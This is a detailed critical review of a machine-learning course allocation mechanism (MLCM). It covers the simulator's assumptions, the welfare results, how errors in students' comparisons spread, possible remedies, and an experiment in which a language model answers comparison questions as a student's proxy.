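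The simulator derives complements and substitutes from a grid containing every course. In the researchers' illustration, 30 courses fill five rows of six. Suppose Course 9, in the second row, is one of a student's favourites and the simulator picks it as a centre for her. The four courses directly above, below and beside it (3, 15, 8 and 10) overlap with it, so all five are substitutes. The four diagonal to it (2, 4, 14 and 16) are related but overlap less, so they and Course 9 are complements. All students share the grid, but their centres differ, so two courses can be substitutes for one student and unrelated for another.

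The percentage that the simulator adds or subtracts depends on how many courses a student takes from one of these sets. Suppose two complements earn a bonus of 10% and three earn 20%. A student who values Courses 9, 2 and 4 at 90, 40 and 30 would then value all three together at

(90 + 40 + 30) × 1.2 = 192.

The grid lets the researchers control how many complements and substitutes there are, and it keeps preferences simple enough for a solver to find the schedule a student would truly like best at any given prices. It isn't meant to resemble a real curriculum.

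### Adding mistakes to the form

Four settings control the mistakes.

- **Forgotten scores.** Each student leaves about half of the courses blank, starting with those she values least.
- **Forgotten adjustments.** If she has scored both courses in a pair, she still omits the adjustment about 48% of the time.
- **Inaccurate scores.** The simulator adds a random error to each score, with a standard deviation of 23 points when there are nine popular courses and 17 when there are six. With the larger error, a course worth 60 gets a score between 37 and 83 about two-thirds of the time.
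- **Inaccurate adjustments.** Each adjustment she enters is wrong by up to 20% in either direction.

Soumalias and colleagues chose these values to make the simulated forms resemble those from the Wharton laboratory experiment.

| | Wharton laboratory | Nine popular courses | Six popular courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses with a score | 12.45 | 12.49 | 12.49 |
| Courses scored 50 or higher | 6.27 | 6.17 | 6.16 |
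| Adjustments, mean | 1.08 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Adjustments, median | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Comparisons that agree with the form | 84% | 81% | 83% |
| Median gap when they disagree | 13.4% | 15.5% | 13.3% |

The match with the laboratory is close, especially with six popular courses. But the main results use nine, where the forms contradict 19% of comparisons instead of 16%, and by larger amounts. Reducing all four kinds of error by a tenth would make both the rate and the size of the contradictions match the laboratory almost exactly, although students would then score nearly 14 courses. The main setting therefore gives MLCM somewhat more error to correct than the real forms contained.

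The table also compares only forms and contradictions. Many different sets of preferences could produce similar forms, so a good match doesn't show that the simulated students want the same kinds of schedules as real ones.

### The main results

In the main setting, 100 students each want up to five of 25 courses, or up to 500 seats in total. There are 625 seats, 1.25 times that number, which is close to Wharton's ratio. The researchers simulated 500 such classes and gave every mechanism the same faulty forms. For MLCM, they assumed that every student answers the same number of comparison questions, all correctly.

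The table gives true utility as a percentage of what the average student gets when Course Match has complete and accurate preferences. The last column is for the worst-off student in each class.

| Mechanism | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Course Match, full information | 100.0 | 73.1 |
| Course Match, form without mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |
| Course Match | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 76.5 | 30.3 |
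| MLCM, 1 comparison | 80.1 | 42.6 |
| MLCM, 5 comparisons | 85.2 | 49.0 |
| MLCM, 10 comparisons | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| MLCM, 15 comparisons | 89.2 | 53.9 |
| MLCM, 20 comparisons | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| MLCM, 10 random comparisons | 79.9 | 42.2 |
| MLCM, 20 random comparisons | 80.9 | 44.1 |
| MLCM, 10 naïve comparisons | 86.7 | 46.3 |
| MLCM, 20 naïve comparisons | 88.8 | 47.7 |

Course Match falls 20.7 percentage points short of full information. Ten comparisons close 40% of that gap (8.3 percentage points), and 20 close 53% (10.9 percentage points). If a typical student would get a schedule worth 400 points with full information, she would get one worth about 317 under Course Match and about 350 under MLCM with ten comparisons, a gain of 10.5%. For the worst-off student, ten comparisons close 34% of the gap and 20 close 43%.

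The first five comparisons produce about 70% of the gain from ten. Each question adds about half a point to the average between the fifth and the tenth, but only 0.2 points between the fifteenth and the twentieth.

Random questions bring almost no benefit, so the gains depend on choosing the right schedules to compare. After ten questions, OBIS beats the naïve rule by only 0.9 points for the average student, but by 5.9 points for the worst-off student. Its advantage is greater when competition is fierce, which is when knowing a student's second and third choices should help most. With 1.5 seats for every seat demanded and nine popular courses, both rules give an average of 87.7 after ten questions. With 1.1 seats and six popular courses, OBIS reaches 89.6 and the naïve rule 85.9.

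The average student gains 2.8 points when Course Match replaces a random serial dictatorship, in which students choose in a random order, and another 8.3 points from answering ten comparison questions. Soumalias and colleagues conclude that reporting mistakes affect welfare more than the choice of mechanism does. For the worst-off student, however, the two gains are about equal, at 11.2 and 10.7 points.

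The test also puts the dictatorship at a disadvantage, because a computer chooses for each student using her faulty form. In practice, a student can look at the remaining courses and choose for herself, so she can't lose a course by forgetting to score it. The University of Massachusetts Amherst registers students in order of seniority. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (Bissias, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports, from discussions with the university's decision makers, that one advantage of this system is that students don't have to state their full preferences.

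### Why a form without mistakes scores 98.8

If students made no mistakes on the form, Course Match would score 98.8 in this simulator. Mistakes therefore account for 19.5 of the 20.7 lost points, and preferences that the form can't express account for the other 1.2. For this reason, Soumalias and colleagues credit MLCM's gains mainly to correcting mistakes.

That result depends heavily on how the simulator creates complements. In the example above, three courses worth 90, 40 and 30 earn a bonus of 20%, or 32 points. The form has no box for three courses, but the student can enter the 10% bonus for each pair:

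13 + 12 + 7 = 32.

The total is exactly right. It is also right for any number of courses if each additional course raises the percentage by the same amount, because each course is then in one more pair. The form is wrong only when the percentage rises unevenly. If three courses earned 40%, the correct bonus would be 64, but the pair adjustments would add up to only 32.

The simulator also leaves out preferences that depend on the timetable, such as wanting a class every day, though the laboratory experiment found some evidence of these. It doesn't include a bonus for completing a specialisation, which a student would lose by missing one course. Because simulated students never misjudge a comparison, the researchers had to set the form errors high enough to explain nearly all the contradictions seen in the laboratory. Some of the laboratory contradictions probably came from missing boxes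 or careless comparisons.

The score of 98.8 is mostly a consequence of the simulation's assumptions, so it isn't good evidence that pair adjustments are enough for real students. If real students have preferences that pair adjustments can't express, an MVNN could still represent them, but ten answers might not be enough to learn them. MLCM would then have more errors to correct, but correcting them would be harder, so its gains could be larger or smaller.

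### Changing the competition and the preferences

The next table shows how ten comparisons perform with different numbers of seats and popular courses. The last row is for students with additive preferences, who treat no courses as complements or substitutes.

| Popular courses | Seats per seat demanded | Course Match, average | MLCM, average | Gain for average student | Gain for worst-off student |
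|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.1 | 79.5 | 87.5 | 10.1% | 24.2% |
| 9 | 1.25 | 79.3 | 87.6 | 10.5% | 25.8% |
| 9 | 1.5 | 79.0 | 87.7 | 11.0% | 28.7% |
| 6 | 1.1 | 84.1 | 89.6 | 6.5% | 17.4% |
| 6 | 1.25 | 83.8 | 89.4 | 6.7% | 16.5% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 83.6 | 89.7 | 7.3% | 18.7% |
| 9, additive | 1.25 | 85.5 | 93.2 | 9.0% | 24.5% |

The gain depends much more on the number of popular courses than on the number of seats. It is smaller with six popular courses than with nine, partly because students make smaller errors in those simulations, so there is less to gain from correcting them. Soumalias and colleagues treat nine popular courses as the more realistic case and describe six as extreme. But the simulations with six better match the contradictions observed in the laboratory, so a gain of about 7% is at least as believable as the headline figure of 10.5%.

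With six popular courses and a supply ratio of 1.25, a single comparison leaves the average at 83.8, the same as Course Match, so students who answer only one question gain nothing on average. Ten random comparisons lower the average to 82.9. Replacing the form's totals with a model's predictions therefore seems to cause some loss, which well-chosen questions have to make up before they produce a net gain.

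Additive preferences are easier to learn. Ten comparisons close 53% of the gap when preferences are additive, compared with 40% in the main test. However, the additive test uses less realistic forms, because students score only about 9.5 courses on average.

### Changing the number of mistakes

The researchers also multiplied all four error settings by the same factor, from 0.5 to 1.5, and ran 100 simulated classes for each value. They held the number of popular courses at nine and seats at 1.25.

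| Error factor | Courses scored | Comparisons that agree with the form | Median gap when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.8 | 93% | 3.8% |
| 0.75 | 15.6 | 87% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 12.5 | 81% | 15.5% |
| 1.25 | 9.4 | 75% | 21.6% |
| 1.5 | 6.2 | 66% | 26.8% |

MLCM with ten comparisons beat Course Match throughout this range, and its lead grew as the forms got worse. At a factor of 1.5, it raised average utility by 24.2% and the worst-off student's utility by 66%. This is an extreme case, however, because students at that factor score barely more courses than they need for one schedule.

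The lower half of the range is more relevant, because students at a real school have much longer than ten minutes to fill in the form. MLCM still had an advantage at a factor of 0.5 in one combination of seats and popular courses, but for the other five, Soumalias and colleagues report a clear advantage only from 0.75 upwards. A school whose students already fill in the form carefully might therefore gain little.

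Soumalias and colleagues raised their estimated gain between an earlier version of the paper and the later one, from 4–9% to 7–11% for the average student and from 10–21% to 17–29% for the worst-off.

### Should one student opt in?

The learning feature may not help every student, even if the class gains on average. To measure its effect on individual students, Soumalias and colleagues held prices fixed and compared the schedule each student would get from her form with the one she would get from her model after ten comparisons. They ran this comparison for 10,000 simulated students in each setting, first assuming that no classmates used the feature and then that all of them did. The figures below are for 1.25 seats.

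| Popular courses | Classmates using the feature | Better off | Worse off | No difference | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | 78.5% | 10.4% | 11.1% | 14.5% |
| 9 | All | 74.9% | 14.0% | 11.0% | 13.3% |
| 6 | None | 71.9% | 17.1% | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| 6 | All | 66.2% | 23.4% | 10.4% | 7.8% |

In every row of the table, students gain on average from opting in, but between one in ten and almost one in four end up with a worse schedule. (The paper's text puts the highest share at 22.5%, but its table lists 23.4%.) Students who lose get a schedule worth about 9–10% less to them, while those who gain get one worth 15–20% more.

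These students answered every question correctly but still end up worse off, because ten answers leave many of the model's predictions untested and training on one comparison can make another prediction worse. More questions help only gradually. Asking 20 questions instead of ten lowers the share of students who are worse off from 10.4% to 8.0% in the first row and from 23.4% to 21.0% in the last.

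Asking students to make one last comparison, between the form's best schedule and the model's, could reduce these losses. A school should also tell students about the risk, since an offer to "improve your schedule" would mislead those who end up worse off.

A student gains slightly less from opting in when everyone else has also opted in. Soumalias and colleagues don't report whether a student who doesn't opt in does worse when her classmates do than when nobody does. That could happen if more accurate models raised the prices of the courses she wants. A school would want to know this before calling the feature optional, because students with jobs or children may have less time for extra questions.

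### Computing time

In the main setting, Course Match took 24 minutes to find prices, while MLCM with ten comparisons took seven minutes per price search. MLCM normally needs two searches, so its total is about 14 minutes.

MLCM uses more complicated models but runs faster because it can shorten the envy check, which ensures that no student would prefer any part of a lower-ranked student's schedule to her own. A five-course schedule has 32 parts, counting the empty one and the whole. With form totals, the program has to check all 32, because a negative adjustment can make a part worth more than the whole. An MVNN never values a part above the whole, so the program only has to check the whole schedule.

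Finding one student's best schedule takes only about five times as long with 350 courses as with 25, so Soumalias and colleagues infer that the complete price search would also be manageable for large catalogues.

Speed is probably not an obstacle, then, but the welfare results all come from catalogues of 25 courses. A student at a school with 350 courses might score 15. At the settings used in the simulations, MLCM's rule for blanks would then give each of the other 335 courses half of her lowest score, including hundreds she doesn't want to take. Nobody has shown that ten comparisons would produce the same gain in those conditions.

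### How strong is the evidence?

The margin of error for each average is small, about 0.2 points. However, it reflects only the variation between simulated classes and would be just as small if the simulator modeled students very inaccurately.

MLCM's designers also built the simulator, and the two share some assumptions, such as that every blank on the form is an oversight. The designers also tuned the network by checking its predictions against simulated students' true utilities, which no school could do. But they used a separate simulated class for this and kept the same settings in all later tests. They have published the simulator's code, so other researchers can try different assumptions.

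In the simulation, every student takes part and answers the twentieth question as carefully as the first, so the results don't reflect low participation or fatigue. Asking students for ten comparisons seems reasonable, since those in the Wharton laboratory answered up to 19 each, but they had come to take part in an experiment. If only three in ten students at a real school used the feature, the average gain across the class would probably be around 3–4%, even if each participant gained as much as in the main simulation.

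In their 2025 follow-up, Soumalias and colleagues again used simulated students, with a language model answering the comparisons, so that study doesn't fill this gap.

### A trial with real students

Soumalias and colleagues propose a trial at a university that already uses Course Match. The university would allocate courses with MLCM and work out the schedule each student would have received from Course Match. It would then ask every student in a survey which of the two schedules she prefers. It would also record how many students used the learning feature and how many questions they answered.

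This sensible design would measure take-up directly. The university should hide which schedule is which and send the survey before it announces the results, because students may grow attached to a schedule once they have it. A class of 100 would easily be large enough to detect a split as wide as the 78% to 10% in the simulation, but it might be too small to detect a narrower one, such as the 56 to 42 by which A-CEEI beat the old auction in the laboratory.

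A web search in December 2026 found no report of a university using MLCM to allocate real courses. Wharton's *Course Match* page for autumn 2026 lists the release of schedules five days after the deadline for entering preferences, with no period in between for answering comparison questions. Columbia Business School doesn't describe such a step either. The *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* page of the Zurich Center for Market Design, the designers' research centre, lists MLCM among research papers and doesn't mention any school that uses it.

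### Real ratings from Amherst

A university could learn something without changing its registration system by simulating course assignment with real preferences instead of invented ones. Bissias and colleagues surveyed computer science students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in May 2024, just after the students had told the university which courses they wanted for the autumn. Of 2,308 students, 1,065 responded and 700 gave usable answers. Participants received a $10 gift card.

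The department offered 96 course sections. Each student saw a list suited to her year and interests, averaging 82 sections for final-year undergraduates and 26 for master's students. She rated each section from 1 (not interested) to 7 (very interested), or 8 if her degree required it. The data are public, and so is software that generates artificial students with similar tastes.

Bissias and colleagues used the ratings to compare four allocation mechanisms, though not Course Match, which they hope to add. Their results suggest that the choice of mechanism can matter a great deal even when everyone reports accurately. In a simulation of the whole department, the university's seniority system left about 110 students without any course they wanted, while a method called Yankee Swap left no students in that position. Yankee Swap repeatedly lets the student with the fewest wanted courses take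 another, if necessary from someone who can replace it without loss.

For MLCM, researchers could use the ratings to test whether demand at a real university is as concentrated as in the simulator, and whether the gains survive with 96 sections and real timetable clashes. The ratings can't replace the simulator completely. Bissias and colleagues kept the survey manageable by not asking about combinations of courses, so the data contain no complements, substitutes or comparisons between schedules. Every course also started with a rating of 1, so a course that a student overlooked looks the same as one she didn't want. Researchers would still have to simulate the mistakes that students make on the form.

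A second survey could fill most of these gaps by asking the same students for ratings and about 20 comparisons between schedules. A researcher could train each student's model on her ratings and half of her comparisons, then check whether it predicts the other half better than her ratings alone do. A smaller version of this test could use the Wharton laboratory data, which include a form and about 13 comparisons for each student.

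## What happens when answers are wrong

MLCM's gains of 7–11% come from simulations in which students answer every comparison correctly. Soumalias and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that Budish and Kessler treated students' comparisons as the truth when checking the form, and by citing two older papers as evidence that comparisons take little mental effort. In 2025, they went further and wrote that prior work generally justifies assuming near-perfect accuracy from real students. Neither of the older papers measured how accurately people choose between schedules.

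### The evidence for accurate answers

Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, studied voters who prefer candidates closer to their favourite on a line, such as left to right in politics. The paper proves how many comparisons it takes to find a voter's ranking and tests the algorithms on randomly generated voters. It describes comparisons as simple, natural questions, but no people answered them in the study, and the options were single candidates instead of bundles.

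*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) studies decisions about prenatal testing. Each question offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The researchers tested their method on the stored preferences of 51 pregnant women, so nobody answered the new questions in person.

Chajewska and colleagues say that people find such questions hard and that many give inconsistent answers even after training. Answers are least reliable near the point of indifference, where the two options are equally good. Their method makes questions easier by mostly avoiding that point, and its questions were on average 0.21 away from it on a scale from 0 to 1. OBIS, by contrast, tends to ask about options that are almost equally good.

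The best available estimate of the error rate, roughly 8% per answer, comes from the repeated question in the Wharton laboratory. Repeating a question can't reveal a mistake that a student made both times. Newer research still assumes that people answer comparison questions reliably. *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations*, from November 2026, says people can compare bundles reliably because they don't have to put a number on either one.

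### How one mistake spreads

Suppose OBIS has sorted seven schedules from S1 (the best) to S7, and now adds a new one, N, which the student prefers to all of them.

1. OBIS compares N with S4, in the middle of the list. The student misreads the screen and picks S4.
2. OBIS now searches only the lower half and compares N with S6. She correctly picks N.
3. It compares N with S5. She correctly picks N again.

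N lands in fifth place. The program records N's order relative to all seven other schedules, and four of these comparisons are false, because N should be above S1, S2, S3 and S4. A rule that used each answer only once would record three comparisons, one of them false.

Sorting the first seven schedules takes up to 14 answers. One mistake in 17 answers (6%) can therefore make 4 of the 28 pairs in the training data (14%) false.

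An early mistake does the most damage. If she had answered the first question correctly and made her mistake on the second, N would have landed third, creating two false pairs. A mistake on the third question would have put N second, creating one. A mistake also does less damage if she picks S4 because she likes it almost as much as N, since N then probably belongs next to S4 and the error moves it by only a place or so.

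OBIS can't detect the mistake because it never asks a question whose answer it can infer from earlier answers, so the student has no chance to contradict herself. The model learns from the false pairs and lowers its predictions for N and probably for similar schedules, which affects what OBIS asks next. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) calls noisy comparisons "double trouble" because they harm both the model and the choice of questions.

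Even a truthful answer can lead a binary search to the wrong ranking if the program makes a wrong assumption about the person. In an example from Conitzer, eight candidates stand in order from left to right. A left-wing voter ranks them 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 7, 8, because candidate 5 is a friend. The program first asks her to compare candidates 4 and 5. She truthfully chooses 5, so the program treats her as a right-wing voter and ends up with the ranking 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6, 7, 8, which has nine of the 28 pairs in the wrong order.

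### Testing MLCM with wrong answers

In an appendix to their main paper, Soumalias and colleagues tested MLCM with students who sometimes answer wrongly. Each simulated student answered ten questions, and each answer had the same fixed probability of being wrong, however different the two schedules were. They tried probabilities from 0 to 16%, with 500 simulated classes for each and 1.25 seats for every seat demanded. The gains shrank as the error rate rose. The table compares the two ends of the range.

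| Popular courses | Student | Gain over Course Match, no wrong answers | Gain, 16% wrong | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Average | 10.5% | 6.2% | 41% |
| 9 | Worst-off | 25.8% | 13.1% | 49% |
| 6 | Average | 6.7% | 3.5% | 48% |
| 6 | Worst-off | 16.5% | 7.7% | 53% |

Soumalias and colleagues concluded that MLCM is robust to wrong answers. In their 2025 paper, which proposes an alternative, they wrote that MLCM "loses half its efficacy" at an error rate of 16%. Both descriptions fit the table, since MLCM beat Course Match at every error rate tested but lost about half of its advantage at the highest rate. In the main setting, the average student did slightly worse with ten answers, 16% of them wrong, than with five correct answers (about 84.2 against 85.2, where full information gives 100).

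The gains remain because even unreliable answers are more accurate than the model's predictions. On OBIS's questions, the model predicts the student's choice correctly only 50–60% of the time, while a student with a 16% error rate is right 84% of the time. But errors do make each answer much less informative. When both answers are equally likely, a student who never makes mistakes provides 1 bit of information per answer, compared with 0.60 bits at an 8% error rate and 0.37 bits at 16%.

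The researchers call a 16% error rate extremely high because it would make comparisons less accurate than the form, which contradicted 15.59% of comparisons in the laboratory. But treating 15.59% as the form's error rate assumes that every comparison was correct, so it can't show how accurate the comparisons were. If their true error rate is about 8% and the gain falls steadily between the two ends of the range, MLCM would raise average utility by about 8% with nine popular courses and 5% with six.

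The test may exaggerate the harm from wrong answers, since real students probably err more often when two schedules are almost equally good, and those errors do less harm. But it leaves out fatigue and any misunderstanding that affects several answers at once.

### Why people give inconsistent answers

MLCM trains on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for some kinds of mistake but not others.

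| Problem | Example | Does Bradley–Terry represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | She clicks on the wrong schedule | Poorly, because it treats a slip between very different schedules as almost impossible |
| Near-indifference | She likes two schedules almost equally | Yes |
| Cycle | She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A | Only as a result of chance |
| Fatigue | By the fifteenth question, she has stopped reading carefully | No |
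| Changing preferences | She loses interest in a course while answering | No |

Slips are a particular problem for training. If the predicted utilities differ by 5, the model gives the worse schedule a 0.7% chance of being chosen. Because that choice is so unlikely under the model, a misclick changes the weights more than a wrong answer about two similar schedules would.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) instead models near-indifference by assuming that a person can misjudge the difference between two options by up to a fixed margin, so she always answers correctly when the true difference is larger. According to *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), people can also become unreliable when two options have too little in common, which neither approach captures. For example, a student comparing two five-course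 schedules has to weigh only two courses if the schedules share the other four, but ten if they share none.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each schedule a single utility, so it can't represent a student who consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It can still produce such a cycle by chance. If the three schedules have equal utility and each pair is compared once, this happens a quarter of the time.

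A person can also give different answers to the same question at different times without making a mistake. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) separates response errors from preferences that depend on the person's circumstances. A student might prefer finance courses on the day of a bank interview and other courses a week later. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) shows that a model that assumes the wrong kind of preferences can also rule out a person's true ones. MLCM would have this problem with a student who prefers four courses to the same four plus a fifth, because its networks can never predict that adding a course makes a schedule worse.

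Fatigue could be especially costly with OBIS. Later questions add schedules to a longer list, so a late mistake can create more false pairs.

### Remedies and what they cost

A program could ask each question twice, and a third time if the answers differ. If errors are independent, this cuts an error rate of 8% to about 2%, and 16% to about 7%. But each comparison then takes an average of 2.1 to 2.3 answers, so ten answers would cover only four or five comparisons. In the simulations, five error-free comparisons did only slightly better than ten with 16% wrong, so repeating every question is probably not worthwhile.

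Repeating a question also fails if the student makes the same mistake each time, perhaps because she has misunderstood what a course covers. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* and explained that no method can then reliably sort a list perfectly. When the error rate is below a quarter, their algorithm can put every item in a list of n items within a distance proportional to log n of its correct place, and they proved that no algorithm can guarantee a distance that grows more slowly with n. This is useful for very long lists, but for ten schedules log₂ n is about 3, so even if the constant were 1, the best schedule could end up fourth.

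A school could estimate its own error rate with little extra effort by repeating one question per student. With 400 students, it could measure the share who contradict themselves to within about 3.5 percentage points.

Finding N's place among seven sorted schedules takes three questions if every answer is correct, but at least six if one answer may be wrong. With q questions, each of the eight possible places has q + 1 possible sets of answers, one with no mistake and one for a mistake on each question. The program can always identify the place only if all 8(q + 1) sets are different. Since q yes-or-no questions have 2^q possible sets of answers, 8(q + 1) can't exceed 2^q, and the smallest q that satisfies this is 6.

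*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* takes a similar approach by allowing a set fraction of comparisons to be wrong. If one answer in ten may be wrong, the program keeps every possible set of preferences that agrees with at least nine of the ten. This needs no extra questions, but the answers rule out fewer possibilities. Getting every comparison right takes many more questions. *Complexity of Round-Robin Allocation with Potentially Noisy Queries* (2024) analyses a case in which a program must decide correctly about many separate pairs of items. With an 8% error rate, asking once about each of 50 pairs would get them all right less than 2% of the time.

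Some methods don't require the answers to form a consistent ranking. Soumalias and colleagues considered one by Ailon but estimated that it would take more than 100,000 questions per student, because it doesn't use the similarities between schedules.

**Checking the result.** Conitzer suggests comparing each pair of neighbours in the finished ranking, and sorting from scratch if any answer disagrees. Eight schedules would need seven checks. In the OBIS example, asking the student to compare N with S1 would be enough to reveal a problem, because she would pick N, contradicting the list. The program would still have to work out which answer was wrong.

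Allowing students to answer "no preference" could save questions. If the student had no preference between N and S4, OBIS could place them side by side and stop after one question instead of three. But tired students might choose this option to avoid thinking.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek point out that when two alternatives are nearly tied, finding the better one can take many questions, even though choosing the wrong one would lose little value. Their program stops asking when the chance of losing more than 5% of the best alternative's value is low enough. In simulations, this saved 11–36% of the additional comparisons allowed.

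**Weighting answers.** In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), users choose between vibration patterns and rate their confidence, and the model gives more weight to confident answers. A school could do the same without asking more comparison questions, though students would have to rate their confidence each time. The Wharton experiment gives some reason to think this would help, since the form matched 92% of strong preferences but only 84% of all choices. MLCM could also give less weight to pairs it inferred, so that one wrong answer didn't count several times. Another option is to train with an existing loss that tolerates errors, as Soumalias and colleagues did for answers from a language model.

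A student who doubts her answers can opt out and use her form entries. This requires no more questions but discards everything the model learned from her comparisons. The school could instead ask her to choose between the schedule her form ranks highest and the one the model ranks highest, but that adds a question, and she could get it wrong too.

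## Letting a language model answer the comparisons

A student will answer perhaps ten or twenty comparisons, and get some of them wrong. In 2025, Soumalias and colleagues proposed having a large language model (LLM) answer as the student's proxy, using a description the student has written. The LLM's answers are less reliable than the student's, but it can give hundreds of them with no further effort from the student.

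### One description, 300 answers

The student fills in the usual form and writes a single description of what she wants. MLCM then works as before, except that double Thompson sampling selects about 300 pairs of schedules that might be her best, and the proxy uses her description to choose one schedule from each pair.

The LLM only supplies training data. The mechanism still needs a small network to predict the value of any schedule, because a price search can need billions of calculations, which would be far too slow and expensive with an LLM.

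A description can include preferences that the form cannot record. In one example, a student wants her classes close together so that she gets an extra day off, and prefers laboratory sections in the morning. One sentence can also cover a whole category of courses. But the simulated student shown in the paper cares only about courses and combinations of courses, so the results provide little evidence about this advantage.

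### Reasoning before choosing

When the researchers asked the proxy only for a choice, it often got details wrong, especially if the description was long and named many courses. So they gave it a template to fill in before choosing. For each schedule, the proxy lists the courses and how much the student likes them, then any complements, then any substitutes. It then weighs these in a few sentences and picks the better schedule. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, raised the proxy's accuracy from 60% to 72%.

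The written steps also show how the proxy goes wrong. In one answer, it lists Courses 12 and 22 as complements that help significantly and, a few lines later, as substitutes that do moderate harm. Its choice was still correct, perhaps because both schedules contained the pair. In another, the two schedules were almost equally good, and the proxy chose the wrong one because it counted the categories in which each was better without weighing the categories by importance.

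### A loss that tolerates wrong answers

With ordinary cross-entropy, surprising answers change the weights the most. If 28% of the answers are wrong, many of the surprising ones will be mistakes.

Soumalias and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss from Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, who developed it for image recognition with mislabelled pictures. If the model gave probability p to the answer it then received, the two losses are

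cross-entropy = −ln p,

generalised cross-entropy = (1 − p^q) / q.

The designer chooses a value of q above 0 and at most 1. As q approaches 0, the second formula approaches the first. When q is 1, the loss is 1 − p. Soumalias and colleagues used q = 0.3.

The table compares the two losses. "Pull" is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap between the two predicted utilities. It is 1 − p for cross-entropy and p^q × (1 − p) for the generalised version.

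| Probability the model gave the answer | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.3 | Pull, cross-entropy | Pull, generalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.66 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

With cross-entropy, an answer to which the model assigned a 1% probability influences training twice as much as one to which it assigned 50%, but with the generalised loss it has only about 60% as much influence.

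However, a correct answer also has less effect when it contradicts a confident mistake, and a larger q makes this worse. On a standard 100-class image dataset, Zhang and Sabuncu found that a network trained with q = 1 reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while one trained with cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven.

In the course simulations, the generalised loss raised the value of students' schedules by 19.3%, compared with 8.3% for cross-entropy. Both losses had the same computing time for tuning, so the comparison is fair.

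### Results with simulated students

The researchers used the MLCM simulator but gave every course unlimited seats. Llama 3.1 8B, a small LLM that anyone can download, turned each simulated student's true preferences into a description and then acted as the proxy.

Over 100 runs, the average schedule was worth 19.3% more than the one the student would have received from her form alone. She did better in 74% of runs and worse in 26%. In the same simulation, MLCM's gain was 14.2% when students answered 20 questions themselves without mistakes. The proxy's lead could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for its gain, 12.8% to 25.8%, includes 14.2%.

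The next table shows what happened when the researchers changed one part of the design at a time. The form's result is 100.

| Version | Proxy's accuracy | Average value | 95% margin | Runs in which the student gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.3% | 119.3 | ±6.5 | 74% |
| ChatGPT as proxy | 73.7% | 121.7 | ±8.8 | 82% |
| ChatGPT as proxy and as student | 72.1% | 120.7 | ±8.4 | 82% |
| No written reasoning | 59.6% | 103.3 | ±6.7 | 60% |
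| Description of about 180 words | 71.7% | 110.4 | ±8.5 | 58% |
| Description of about 80 words | 68.0% | 106.5 | ±8.3 | 52% |

The standard descriptions are much better than those real students are likely to write. The prompt gave the LLM all 25 courses in the student's true order within three tiers, along with every group of complements and substitutes, and told it to leave nothing out. The same simulated student forgets roughly half of her courses when she fills in the form. A real student who forgets a course on the form would probably also leave it out of her description. Some of the 19.3% therefore comes from giving the mechanism a second, nearly complete report of her preferences, and real students have not been shown to provide such a report.

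With 80 words, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. The printed example of that length mentions no complements or substitutes.

The gain also varied unevenly with the quality of the forms. It was 6% when the form mistakes were 10% smaller than standard and 13% when they were 10% larger, both well below the 19.3% in the standard case. These tests had only 50 runs each, so the differences may be noise, but the true gain in the standard case could easily be lower than 19.3%.

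LLMs standing in for people can make different errors than people do. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared LLMs with human bidders in laboratory auctions. The three large LLMs without extended reasoning had trouble with roughly the same auction formats as people did, but their errors differed in size and often in direction. In second-price auctions, people tend to bid too much, while most of the LLMs that made errors bid too little. Shah and colleagues recommend using such simulations to rank designs but not to predict the size of an effect. Describing preferences is a different task from bidding, but the same caution seems sensible here, so the finding that written reasoning helps is more believable than the figure of 19.3%.

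### Unlimited seats

The 19.3% is not directly comparable to the 10.5% that MLCM gained from ten answers in its main test, because students in that test competed for scarce seats.

With unlimited seats there are no prices, and every student gets the schedule her model ranks first. When seats are scarce, a student may have to settle for her fifth or twentieth choice, and questions about her favourites may not show which of these lower-ranked schedules she prefers. Competition can also cancel out some of the gains from better models, because if 60 students want a course with 40 seats, 20 of them can't have it however accurate their models are.

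The two percentages also have different baselines. One compares a student's schedule with the best one in the whole catalogue according to her form, and the other compares it with the one Course Match would give her at market prices.

Seat scarcity may matter little. In MLCM's main test, 20 answers from students raised average utility by 13.7%, close to the 14.2% with unlimited seats. But that test used OBIS rather than double Thompson sampling to choose questions, and Soumalias and colleagues didn't test the proxy with scarce seats.

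### Is 50% accuracy enough?

Soumalias and colleagues state a theorem that the student's true utility function minimises the training loss as long as the proxy's accuracy is above 50%, so the proxy's wrong answers seem harmless.

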